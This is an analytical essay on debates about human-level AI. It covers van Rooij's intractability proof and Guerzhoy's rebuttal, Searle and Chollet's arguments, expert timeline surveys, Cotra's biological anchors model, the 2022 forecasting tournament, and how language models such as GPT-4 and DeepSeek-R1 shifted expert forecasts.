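In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues grant almost everything that the older critics disputed, including that human thought is a form of computation and that a program that behaves like a person exists. But they claim to have proved that finding such a program by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time and data required become astronomical as situations grow more complex. They conclude that any AI systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that seem human-like only until someone tests them properly.

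Their set-up features a fictional engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has much better conditions than any real company. She can draw as many examples as she has time for from a distribution D, which pairs situations with the ways people behave in them. A distribution is a specification of how likely each possible example is. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find a program A, small enough for her computer's memory, that satisfies

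Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n).

Here s is a situation drawn from D, and A(s) is what the program does in it. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s is the set of those a person might display in s. If people might do any of 10 things out of 1,000, a program that guessed at random would succeed 1% of the time. Ingenia's program has to beat that by a margin, ε(n), where n is the length of the description of the situation. The margin can be very small, and it can shrink as n increases, though no faster than some fixed power of n. Her method doesn't have to work every time, so the target looks very easy.

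The proof connects Ingenia's task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver receives sample inputs with yes-or-no answers, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved that this is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large class of problems for which most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists.

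Suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. The solver could feed it the puzzle's samples as if they were situations and behaviours, and test the resulting program on fresh samples. After enough repetitions, a program that beat chance would show that the first case was true, and failure to find one would point to the second. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is presumably impossible, so Ingenia cannot have a fast method.

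Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found the mistake in the step where the solver substitutes one kind of sample for the other. The puzzle's samples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample quickly, whereas Ingenia's come from human behaviour. A method could therefore learn human behaviour very well and still fail on the puzzle. The proof shows only that no fast method can learn every distribution of this broad kind, which computer scientists had essentially known since the 1980s. Some of these distributions are practically impossible to learn by design, such as the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so that nobody can work backwards. Human behaviour has far more structure; people's chess moves, for example, obey the rules of chess.

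Guerzhoy points out that replacing human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet would leave every step of the proof unchanged, although networks have learned to classify those images. The steps would also stay the same if the task were to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale, which a few lines of code can do. Since the proof would imply that even this task is intractable, it cannot show that learning to behave like a person is intractable.

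One possible defence is that people with pen and paper can carry out any algorithm, so human behaviour contains every sort of computation. Guerzhoy doubts this, because human working memory is limited. The learning problem may become much easier if the training data include what people write down along the way. If they don't, it may become artificial, like predicting messages encrypted with a secret key. He also notes that every real learning method has an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to find some patterns more readily than others. A suitable bias lets a method learn things that a blind search would never find. Children presumably have one, since they learn to behave like people within a few years.

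Guerzhoy acknowledges that he has not proved that learning human behaviour is tractable, but the claim that it is intractable is also unproven. Van Rooij and Guest repeated that claim in a 2026 article, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, and van Rooij told Radboud University that scientists can't rely on AI "as if it's a cheat code". Even if the proof were repaired, AI might still overtake people. Van Rooij and colleagues treat human-like and human-level AI as the same goal, but a system can solve problems better than people do without copying how they behave.

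### Searle: doing without understanding

Van Rooij and colleagues expect careful tests to expose the difference between AI and people. The philosopher John Searle's best-known argument, published in 1980, would apply even if tests found no difference. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules and produces answers as good as a native speaker's without understanding any of it. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

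Philosophers still dispute this. A common reply is that the whole system, including the room and the rule book, understands Chinese even if the person doesn't. But we can forecast what AI will be able to do without settling the dispute, because Searle assumes that the room's answers are perfect. If he is right, a machine could do everything a Chinese speaker does in conversation and still understand nothing. By the same reasoning, a machine could do all the work of an AI researcher without understanding it, and the successor it built would be just as capable as if the machine had understood.

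Turing had faced a similar objection from the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only when it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it had felt. Turing imagined an examiner asking the machine whether "a winter's day" would have worked as well in its sonnet as "a summer's day". The machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. If its answers stayed that good, Turing doubted that Jefferson would call them an easy trick. Jefferson could still have said that the machine felt nothing, which matters a great deal for how people ought to treat it but does not affect whether it can write the sonnet.

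People who say that a system "doesn't really understand" often mean that it will make mistakes on unfamiliar problems, which is a different claim from Searle's. That weakness would limit what the system could do, but the evidence for it has to come from the system's mistakes, and Searle's argument provides none.

### Chollet: superhuman AI without an explosion

François Chollet, who created the widely used machine-learning library Keras, published an essay in 2017 that critics cited as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". A copy reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation has the milder title *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Chollet expected civilisation as a whole to create superhuman AI eventually, but he denied that this AI would then rapidly design something much better. Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*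 (2017).

Chollet's first argument was that general intelligence does not exist. He relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no problem-solving method beats random guessing when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial and its use here "not a promising sign", although he found some valuable criticisms elsewhere in the essay. The actual world has patterns, which nearly all of those possible problems lack. Yudkowsky gave the example of a coin that has come up heads a thousand times in a row. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the next toss would still be 50–50, and nobody could learn from experience. In reality, one would bet on heads. A method that finds many kinds of pattern is, for practical purposes, more general than one that finds a single kind. Chollet's mistake resembles the one Guerzhoy found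 in the intractability proof, since both arguments draw conclusions about the actual world from a result about all possible cases.

His second, better argument was that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving a brain alone achieves little. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a clever person born 10,000 years ago would have had few chances to use that cleverness. People with exceptionally high IQs do not take over the world. He concluded that an AI with a superhuman brain would probably achieve no more in the modern world than a smart person does.

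Yudkowsky agreed that any mind needs some experience of its environment, but not that it needs decades of it. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero reached a superhuman level at the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, without studying any human games. The differences between people are also weak evidence of what is possible, because all human brains have nearly the same design and size. Similarly, the abilities of the cleverest chimpanzee don't show the limits of what primates can do, since humans have walked on the moon.

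These are good replies to the claim that a better brain would make little difference, but the Go example proves less about AI research. A Go program can play an enormous number of games against itself, using little time and computing power for each, and the rules determine who has won. An AI researcher has to train a model to find out whether an idea works, which takes more of both. MIRI assumes in its reply that nothing fundamental separates learning Go from learning to do science. That may be true, but the time and computing power needed to test ideas could still greatly affect the speed of progress.

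The third argument matters most for an intelligence explosion. Chollet observed that many systems already improve themselves. Better manufacturing robots help make better manufacturing robots, and investors put their profits into further investments. Science is perhaps the closest comparison, because scientists invent tools that make them better at science. Yet, he argued, physics advanced about as much from 1950 to 2000 as it had from 1900 to 1950, and medicine has improved steadily for decades. As one part of such a system gets better, other parts become bottlenecks. For instance, researchers need longer training and specialise more narrowly. He expected AI to follow the same roughly linear path.

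Chollet stated that self-improving systems cannot achieve exponential progress in practice. Yudkowsky's quickest answer was that the world economy has grown exponentially despite all its bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's statement but does not show that an intelligence explosion would follow, because exponential growth can be slow. An economy growing at 3% a year takes more than twenty years to double.

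Yudkowsky broadly accepted that recent scientific progress had been steady. He blamed bureaucracy and the need for every new scientist to learn from scratch. A machine, he argued, can copy what another has learned. The point about copying is strong, but he gave no evidence that bureaucracy is the main cause. Chollet's explanation, that discoveries get harder as a field advances, fits the same facts.

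Yudkowsky also used a thought experiment to challenge Chollet's claim that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. He imagined AI researchers who think a thousand times faster but run their experiments on ordinary computers. He guessed that progress might be only 50 times faster, because they would be limited to smaller and quicker experiments. On that estimate, experiments would be a large bottleneck, but an intelligence explosion would still be possible. Neither man had measured the speedup, and if it were 2 times instead of 50, Chollet would be much closer to the truth.

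Chollet's later remarks leave the disagreement at about the same point. In an interview excerpt, AI Podcast Clips' *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he agrees that people can speed up any problem-solving process and that self-improvement is real, but says self-improvement typically doesn't lead to an explosion because another part of the system becomes the bottleneck. His laboratory, Ndea, is trying to build AI as inventive as human programmers to accelerate science, according to The Decoder's *Francois Chollet on the end of scaling*.

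## Why experts would not name dates, 2012 to 2022

Most AI researchers of the 2010s thought human-level AI would come eventually, but they disliked saying when. Between February and August 2018, the writer Martin Ford interviewed 23 of the field's most prominent people, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. He asked each for the year by which human-level AI would have a 50% chance of existing. Ford (2018) reports in *Architects of Intelligence* that five refused, 16 answered only anonymously, and only two let him print their dates. Ray Kurzweil repeated his earlier prediction of 2029, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks said 2200. According to Axios' *A look at the surprisingly quarrelsome field of artificial intelligence* (2018), Brooks called Kurzweil's date "nonsense" and thought machines would be only as smart as a mouse by then.

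The 18 guesses average 2099, and only four fall before 2068. Thirteen are a multiple of ten years from 2018, including three at 50 years, three at 100 and two at 150. People who had calculated a date would not choose round numbers so often. Someone who said "a hundred years" probably meant something closer to "not in my lifetime, but I don't rule it out".

### Bostrom's survey and Etzioni's poll

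The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom had run a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, published as *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked 549 people when there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Among the 170 who replied, the median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

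But 72 of the replies came from people who had attended conferences on AGI and were therefore likely to take the idea seriously. The 100 most-cited AI authors, 29 of whom replied, are a better guide to the field. Their median date was 2050. They also doubted that an intelligence explosion would follow quickly. They gave a 5% chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of the arrival of high-level machine intelligence, and a 50% chance within thirty.

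Bostrom used these results in *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book about the dangers of AI. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, thought they gave a misleading picture and arranged a poll of his own. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) asked 193 of its fellows, a rank for researchers with a long record of important work, when "we will achieve" superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the 80 replies:

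| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni described 25 years as "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who considered AI a serious threat, was one of the fellows who had chosen "more than 25 years". He and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They pointed out that Bostrom had asked his respondents about threats and Etzioni had not. They also saw no conflict between the two surveys' dates, since more than half of Bostrom's respondents had said that even a 50% chance of human-level AI was more than 25 years away. Etzioni apologised for quoting a fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald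 Trump, but maintained that claims about AI risk needed data.

Dafoe and Russell were right that a distant danger can still be a danger. But the poll is quite clear evidence about dates, since 74 of the 80 fellows expected no superintelligence before 2041. It is much weaker evidence of how long they expected to wait after that, because someone who thought 26 years and someone who thought a thousand had to tick the same box.

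### The reasons for not naming a date

One reason was that experts remembered the failed predictions of the 1960s. Naming a near date such as 2025 was also riskier than naming a distant one such as 2118, because a researcher might still be working when the near date passed and have to explain the mistake to colleagues.

People also disagreed about what would count as human-level AI. Müller and Bostrom avoided the phrase "human-level" because it provoked resistance, but one expert still replied that he or she could not tell what a "typical human" was. A usable definition needs a lot of detail. Muehlhauser's 2016 version required a machine to match the median paid worker in 95% of occupations, after no more than six months of training, at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. Changing any of those numbers could change the date. Experts had good reason to refuse a vague question, but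 even when Müller and Bostrom gave them a definition, their answers ranged over centuries.

A harder problem was that nobody knew how many ideas were missing. Many of Ford's interviewees told him that an unknown number of hurdles remained before AGI. A researcher of the time might have listed long-term memory, planning at several levels of detail, and some way to combine logical reasoning with statistical learning. But they would not have known how long each would take, whether one discovery might supply several, or whether larger versions of existing systems would acquire them without any new idea.

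Finally, researchers had no accepted way to turn progress into a date. If a program improved from 60% to 70% on some test, they had no theory for working out how much closer AGI was. Muehlhauser found that almost no forecaster explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to find the number they disagreed about. In conversation, he sometimes changed a person's mind about one part of the argument, such as how much weight to give the old failures, but the person rarely changed their date. He suspected that their dates had never been based on those arguments, and that the same might be true of his own. His 70% range for human-level AI ran from 10 to 120 years.

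All four are reasons to be uncertain, but many people treated them as reasons to expect a long wait. Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire because he thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. That view is a forecast, because it rules out superintelligence in the near future. Someone who doesn't know how many ideas are missing can't conclude that there are many. Imagine an expert who thinks AGI needs between one and ten more breakthroughs, each number equally likely, and that each breakthrough takes five years. His expected wait is 27.5 years, and he can truthfully say that he has no idea when AGI will come. He should still give a 20% chance that it comes within ten years, because that is the chance that only one or two breakthroughs are missing.

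### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm would sound

Some researchers proposed waiting for clearer signs before worrying about AGI. In *There's no fire alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that no sign would ever be clear enough for everyone to accept.

Yudkowsky began with a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who had students fill in a questionnaire in a room that gradually filled with smoke. Students who were alone responded 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10% of the time. He concluded that people hold back mainly because they are afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear. It is often weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for leaving.

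For AGI, he expected only signs that people could argue about. His historical examples were inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the Chicago pile that sustained one. Both men knew as much as anyone alive about the problem they were working on. A researcher outside the leading AGI project would know less, and might still say AGI was fifty years away after the project had built it.

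Yudkowsky also described a conference panel at which well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, one tentatively suggested a robot that could empty a dishwasher without breaking anything, and another a high score on Winograd schemas, puzzles like Winograd's sentence about the councilmen. Programs then scored 50 to 60%, and the panellist was confident that none would reach 80 or 90% in two years. A breakthrough came within months, although it fell short of 80%. Yudkowsky stressed the silence, because people who could say what AI would be unable to do in fifty years should have had plenty of examples for the next two.

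He thought that experts judged the distance to AGI by how hard their work felt with current tools. Judging by their articles, they would believe AGI was near once they could see how to build it, once their work stopped being difficult, or once a system impressed them in conversation as a person does. None of these signs gives much warning. A researcher who can see how to build AGI with current tools is already close to having it, and companies pay researchers to work on whatever is still difficult, so their work stays difficult.

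The examples of Wright and Fermi show that an expert's feeling that a technology is far off is poor evidence of how far off it is. They don't show that AGI was near in 2017, though readers sometimes read too much into them. Yudkowsky chose them because the inventors were wrong, and he granted that people had also called powered flight decades away when it really was. One reader who expected AI later than Yudkowsky did replied that seeing no sign of it was still weak evidence of its absence. That seems correct, and it would justify a somewhat later estimate.

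Another reader compared forecasting to rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected number of further rolls is always 20, even just before the 1, so a forecaster could say "twenty years" every year for decades without making a mistake. But the chance of a 1 within the next five rolls is always about 23%, so an expected wait of 20 rolls is no reason to ignore the next five.

Etzioni later suggested watching for "canaries", advances that would warn of AGI as canaries once warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that such warnings help only if they come well before AGI.

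### Two questions with answers 77 years apart

Katja Grace, who founded AI Impacts, and her colleagues ran a much larger survey in May and June 2016. They wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two leading machine-learning conferences of 2015, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that most respondents estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of this happening within 45 years, by 2061, and a 10% chance within nine.

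A random subset of respondents instead estimated when all occupations would be fully automatable, meaning that people could build machines to do any job better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast reached a 50% probability only after 122 years, in 2138.

The date for machines being able to do every occupation should be no later than the date for every task, because occupations consist of tasks. Slow adoption can't explain the difference, since both questions are about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

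The order of the questions may explain part of it. Before estimating when all occupations would be automated, the subset had to give dates for four particular jobs, then name a job they thought would be especially hard to automate and give a date for that too. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that each answer pushed the next one later. The word "occupations" may also have made people think of unemployment, which made an early date less comfortable.

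Whatever the cause, the respondents cannot have had a settled belief about when machines would overtake people, or the two questions would have gotten similar answers. Scott Alexander, a blogger who reviewed the survey in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compared it to a 2010 poll in which more Americans supported the right of "gays" to serve in the military than the right of "homosexuals". People without a firm opinion made one up on the spot, and the wording influenced it. Smaller changes to the AI questions also affected the answers. Respondents gave 2020 as the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of sorting unfamiliar images into classes, but when asked for the chance that it would do so by 2026, they also said 50%.

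Respondents who had studied in Europe gave a median of 80 years until the job of AI researcher would be fully automated, compared with 109 among those from Asia and 124 among those from North America. Yet the field as a whole expected machines to do every task, which would include AI research, in 45 years. Most respondents had evidently not thought about AI speeding up its own development. When Grace and colleagues asked about that directly, 29% thought the argument for an intelligence explosion was probably right, 50% thought it was probably wrong and the rest put it at about even.

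Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same wording, and 740 people responded, about 17% of those she contacted. They gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2060, almost the same date as six years earlier. Alexander calculated that the typical forecast for more specific achievements had moved three years later over those six years. Under "Platt's law", a joke that transformative AI is always thirty years away, it would have moved six.

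Some of the slippage is hard to excuse. An AI system had beaten champion poker players in 2019, but the 2022 respondents did not expect AI to be able to win the World Series of Poker until 2027. Perhaps they suspected a trick question, although they also gave dates years ahead for things that ChatGPT could do three months later. Alexander suspected that they were choosing a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty, and that number would be much the same whenever they were asked. The surveys are decent evidence that most researchers thought human-level AI was possible and not close, but a median date of 2060 should not be treated as a measurement of how far away it was.

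### Cotra's model

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, supplied the kind of model that had been missing. Her *Draft report on AI timelines* (Cotra 2020) forecast when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It became known as the biological anchors model because she used facts about brains and evolution to estimate the compute needed to train such a system.

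A FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Nobody knew how many FLOP training transformative AI would take with the algorithms of 2020, so Cotra made six guesses and gave each a weight. The table is based on an explanation by the research group Epoch AI.

| Anchor | What the training compute should resemble | Typical estimate (FLOP) | Weight |
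|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | All the computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Training a network as powerful as the brain, with feedback after seconds or minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after weeks or years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
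| Genome | Training a network as powerful as the brain, with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Evolution | All the computation in all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that every guess is far too low. The "horizon" is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network has made it better or worse. A network learning to predict the next word gets this feedback immediately, while one learning to run a company might need months. With a longer horizon, each improvement takes more computation, and Cotra considered the horizon the largest uncertainty in the model.

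She then estimated when a developer could afford that much compute. She assumed that the price of compute would halve about every two and a half years and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Combining these assumptions with her estimate of the compute needed gave about an 8% chance that it would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Her more aggressive assumptions gave 2040 and her more conservative ones 2090, according to *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines*.

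*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) traces the most important error in Cotra's forecast to algorithmic progress, the part on which she said she had spent the least time. She had relied mainly on a study of image-recognition programs, which found that the compute needed to match a 2012 program fell 44-fold by 2019, and then assumed that progress towards transformative AI would be slower. She expected algorithms to become roughly 30% more efficient each year, but those for leading AI models became about three times as efficient every year. The biological comparisons look like a more obvious weakness, since the guesses span 13 powers of ten and the evolution anchor treats the average ancestor as a nematode worm. Yudkowsky objected that such comparisons revealed little about AI, and that researchers would probably find a new method that made the calculation irrelevant.

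Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective compute, which counts both more computing and better algorithms, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. A tenfold increase takes less than a year at the observed rate, compared with about 22 months at the expected one. Putting the observed rates into a 2023 extension of Cotra's model moves its date for AGI to about 2030.

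So a single badly chosen input contributed most of a twenty-year error, which is a reason to be wary of models like this. Still, critics could find and correct the input, which they couldn't have done with a guess of "a hundred years". Cotra's uncertainty about the input had been a reason to consider earlier dates as well as later ones. In 2022 she moved her median to 2040.

### The 2022 tournament

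Superforecasters are people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that would be settled within a few years. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 of them together with 89 experts, some on AI and others on nuclear weapons, pandemics or catastrophic risk in general. For four months they made forecasts, argued in teams and revised their answers. The organisers offered prizes for good arguments. Because the answers to the long-range questions would not be known for decades, they scored those forecasts partly by comparing them with other people's.

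Superforecasters and experts predicted when a single AI system would pass a demanding two-hour Turing test, answer questions well across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems and quickly learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The superforecasters' median was 2060 and the experts' was 2046, according to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023). The superforecasters also gave a 1% chance that Bostrom would say AGI existed by 2030 and about a 21% chance that he would say so by 2050, while the experts gave 3% and about 46%. The two groups disagreed about AI more than about any other subject in the tournament.

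The teams that expected AI sooner pointed to recent progress and to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add compute and data. Those that expected it later thought scaling might stop working and AI would then need new breakthroughs. Months of discussion did not settle the disagreement. On the date for the four-part system, the superforecasters' estimates moved closer together, while the AI specialists' estimates moved further apart.

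Neither group clearly deserved more trust. Superforecasters have a record of accuracy, but Hadshar found little evidence that it extends to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. The experts knew more about the subject, though some had probably chosen to study catastrophic risk because they already expected powerful AI. Only nine AI specialists answered the question about the four-part system, and only five answered the one about Bostrom.

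Careful forecasters could be as inconsistent as Grace's respondents. In a follow-up questionnaire, the superforecasters' median answers gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance by 2100, even though the later period includes the earlier one.

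## How language models changed expert forecasts, 2022 to 2025

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, weeks after the forecasting tournament ended, and GPT-4 in March 2023. Within months, some of the best-known people in AI had cut decades from their forecasts. The machine-learning researchers Grace surveyed had moved their date for human-level AI only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022, but they moved it thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023.

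### Predictable gains from scale

A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next word in text it has not seen. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) showed that loss falls smoothly, following a power law, as developers increase model size, data and compute. Under a power law, every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion, in this case about 11%.

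This meant that a company could estimate what an expensive training run would achieve before paying for most of it. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how the company forecast GPT-4's loss from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute. It used the formula

L(C) = aCᵇ + c.

L is the loss, C is the compute, and a, b and c are numbers chosen to fit the results from the small models. Because b is negative, the first term shrinks as compute grows. The second term, c, is the loss that remains however much compute a developer uses, since nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after training began, and it was very accurate. The company also did well at predicting how many short programming problems GPT-4 would solve, although GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest ones.

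GPT-4's exam results made a bigger impression than its loss, because nobody had a formula for predicting from a model's loss whether it could practise law or run an experiment. The table gives each model's approximate percentile among human test-takers.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (law) | 10th | 90th |
| LSAT (law school admission) | 40th | 88th |
| US biology olympiad semifinal | 31st–33rd | 99th–100th |
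| AP Calculus BC | 0–7th | 43rd–59th |
| AP English Literature | 8th–22nd | 8th–22nd |
| Codeforces (competitive programming) | below 5th | below 5th |

GPT-4's bar exam result became famous, but the reported percentile was too high. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025) summarises a reanalysis by Eric Martínez, who put GPT-4 at the 68th percentile of people taking the exam in July and the 45th of qualified attorneys. On the written parts, it reached only the 15th percentile of attorneys. It still passed, which its predecessor had been far from doing. But GPT-4's programming results were very poor, and programming is closer to AI research than law is.

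### Three people who changed their minds and one who did not

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio had shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks. Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist, had written about minds and machines since the 1970s. Shane Legg co-founded DeepMind.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | AI smarter than people is 30 to 50 years away, or more | 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence" (May 2023) |
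| Bengio | Human-level AI is decades or even centuries away | A few years to a few decades (July 2023) |
| Hofstadter | Machines could rival people in principle, but too far in the future to worry about | AI will soon eclipse humanity (mid-2023) |
| Legg | Human-level AI most likely in 2025, with a mean date of 2028 (2011) | A 50% chance by 2028 (2023) |

Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had always assumed that making neural networks more like brains would make them better, but he now suspected that they already learned in a better way than brains do. GPT-4 seemed to contain hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person, with perhaps a hundredth as many connections as a brain. The comparison leaves out that people learn to talk from a tiny fraction of the words GPT-4 needed.

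Bengio was impressed that machines could now hold a conversation and pass for human. He told a US Senate subcommittee that the short end of his new range, about five years, especially worried him because making AI safe would probably take longer.

Hofstadter changed his mind the most abruptly. In June 2022 he published nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter called such answers "cluelessly clueless". About a year later he told an interviewer that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he felt AI was about to far surpass humanity.

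These three are a poor sample of expert opinion, because experts who change their minds get more news coverage than those who don't. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, kept arguing that language models would not lead to human-level AI. Still, Hinton and Bengio both said that the new systems had surprised them, and they had little to gain by admitting that they had misjudged their own field.

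Legg reached his forecast without such a surprise. Around 2000 he read Ray Kurzweil's argument from the growth of computing power and concluded that methods able to use ever more compute and data would become very valuable. He kept almost the same date for over a decade and gave it openly, whereas most of Ford's interviewees would give theirs only anonymously. His forecast has held up well, but so many people made forecasts that a few were bound to look good later. It would be stronger evidence if he had also predicted the intermediate steps in detail.

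### The survey of 2,778 researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, is a better guide to the field. Its 2,778 respondents, researchers who had published in six leading AI venues, answered much the same questions in October 2023 as respondents had in 2022.

| Forecast | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2029 | 2027 |
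| 50% chance of the same | 2060 | 2047 |
| 50% chance that all occupations are fully automatable | 2164 | 2116 |

The two 50% dates for 2023 were still 69 years apart, although the questions were nearly the same. A smaller change of wording also affected the answers. Researchers asked when the chance would reach 50% said in 17 years on average, while those asked for the chance by certain years gave answers that implied 34 years. Even 34 years was less than the 37 in the combined 2022 forecast, so the forecasts did move earlier, whether or not the dates themselves are reliable.

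The forecasts for particular achievements moved much less. Of 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, researchers gave earlier dates for 21 and later dates for 11, and the average date came forward by one year. The dates for 15 of 18 tasks were later than in 2016. ChatGPT seems to have changed researchers' expectations about individual steps towards human-level AI far less than their general sense of how near it was.

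The respondents remained doubtful about an intelligence explosion. The typical respondent gave about an even chance that the argument for one was broadly correct. According to that argument, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. But the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level.

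### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". He said this required only believing in straight lines on a graph.

Aschenbrenner estimated that effective compute was growing tenfold a year, with computing power and algorithmic efficiency each contributing about half an order of magnitude (roughly threefold). This was close to the 10.7-fold rate that turned out to be missing from Cotra's model. Effective compute had grown 30,000-fold to a million-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, and he compared the improvement in the models to a preschooler becoming a clever high-school student. He expected a second jump of the same size, about 100,000-fold, by the end of 2027, and argued that it should take models from the level of a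 high-school student to that of a researcher or engineer.

He added a second source of progress, "unhobbling", which meant letting a model think, take notes and use a computer before answering. Without these, a model is like a person who has to answer a mathematics problem with the first number that comes to mind. He expected unhobbling to give a large gain without a larger model. He also argued that once AI could do AI researchers' work, hundreds of millions of copies might fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year.

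The compute trend rested on decent measurements, but the line from preschooler to researcher did not, because nobody had measured the distance between a high-school student and a researcher in the same units. GPT-4 also had no single place on that scale, since it was better at law than any high-school student but worse at competition programming than most beginners. Simon and Minsky had extrapolated from early successes in a similar way, but they had only a handful of programs to go on, while Aschenbrenner had ten years of steady improvement.

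He also pointed out that spending on training couldn't keep growing so fast for long, since it would soon reach a noticeable share of the economy. He thought that if AGI had not arrived by about the early 2030s, the wait could be much longer. His argument therefore supports a high yearly chance of AGI for a few years and a lower one after that, which a single median date doesn't show.

### Models that learned to reason

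A large unhobbling came three months later, in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first "reasoning model", which worked through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept most of its method secret, but in January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a method for building such a model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to an ordinary language model, using hard questions whose answers a program could check. The model wrote several attempts at each question, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, DeepSeek gave the first version, R1-Zero, no human examples of how to reason. The model nevertheless began to check its own work and try other approaches, and its score on a competition for strong American high-school mathematicians rose from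 about 16% to more than 70%.

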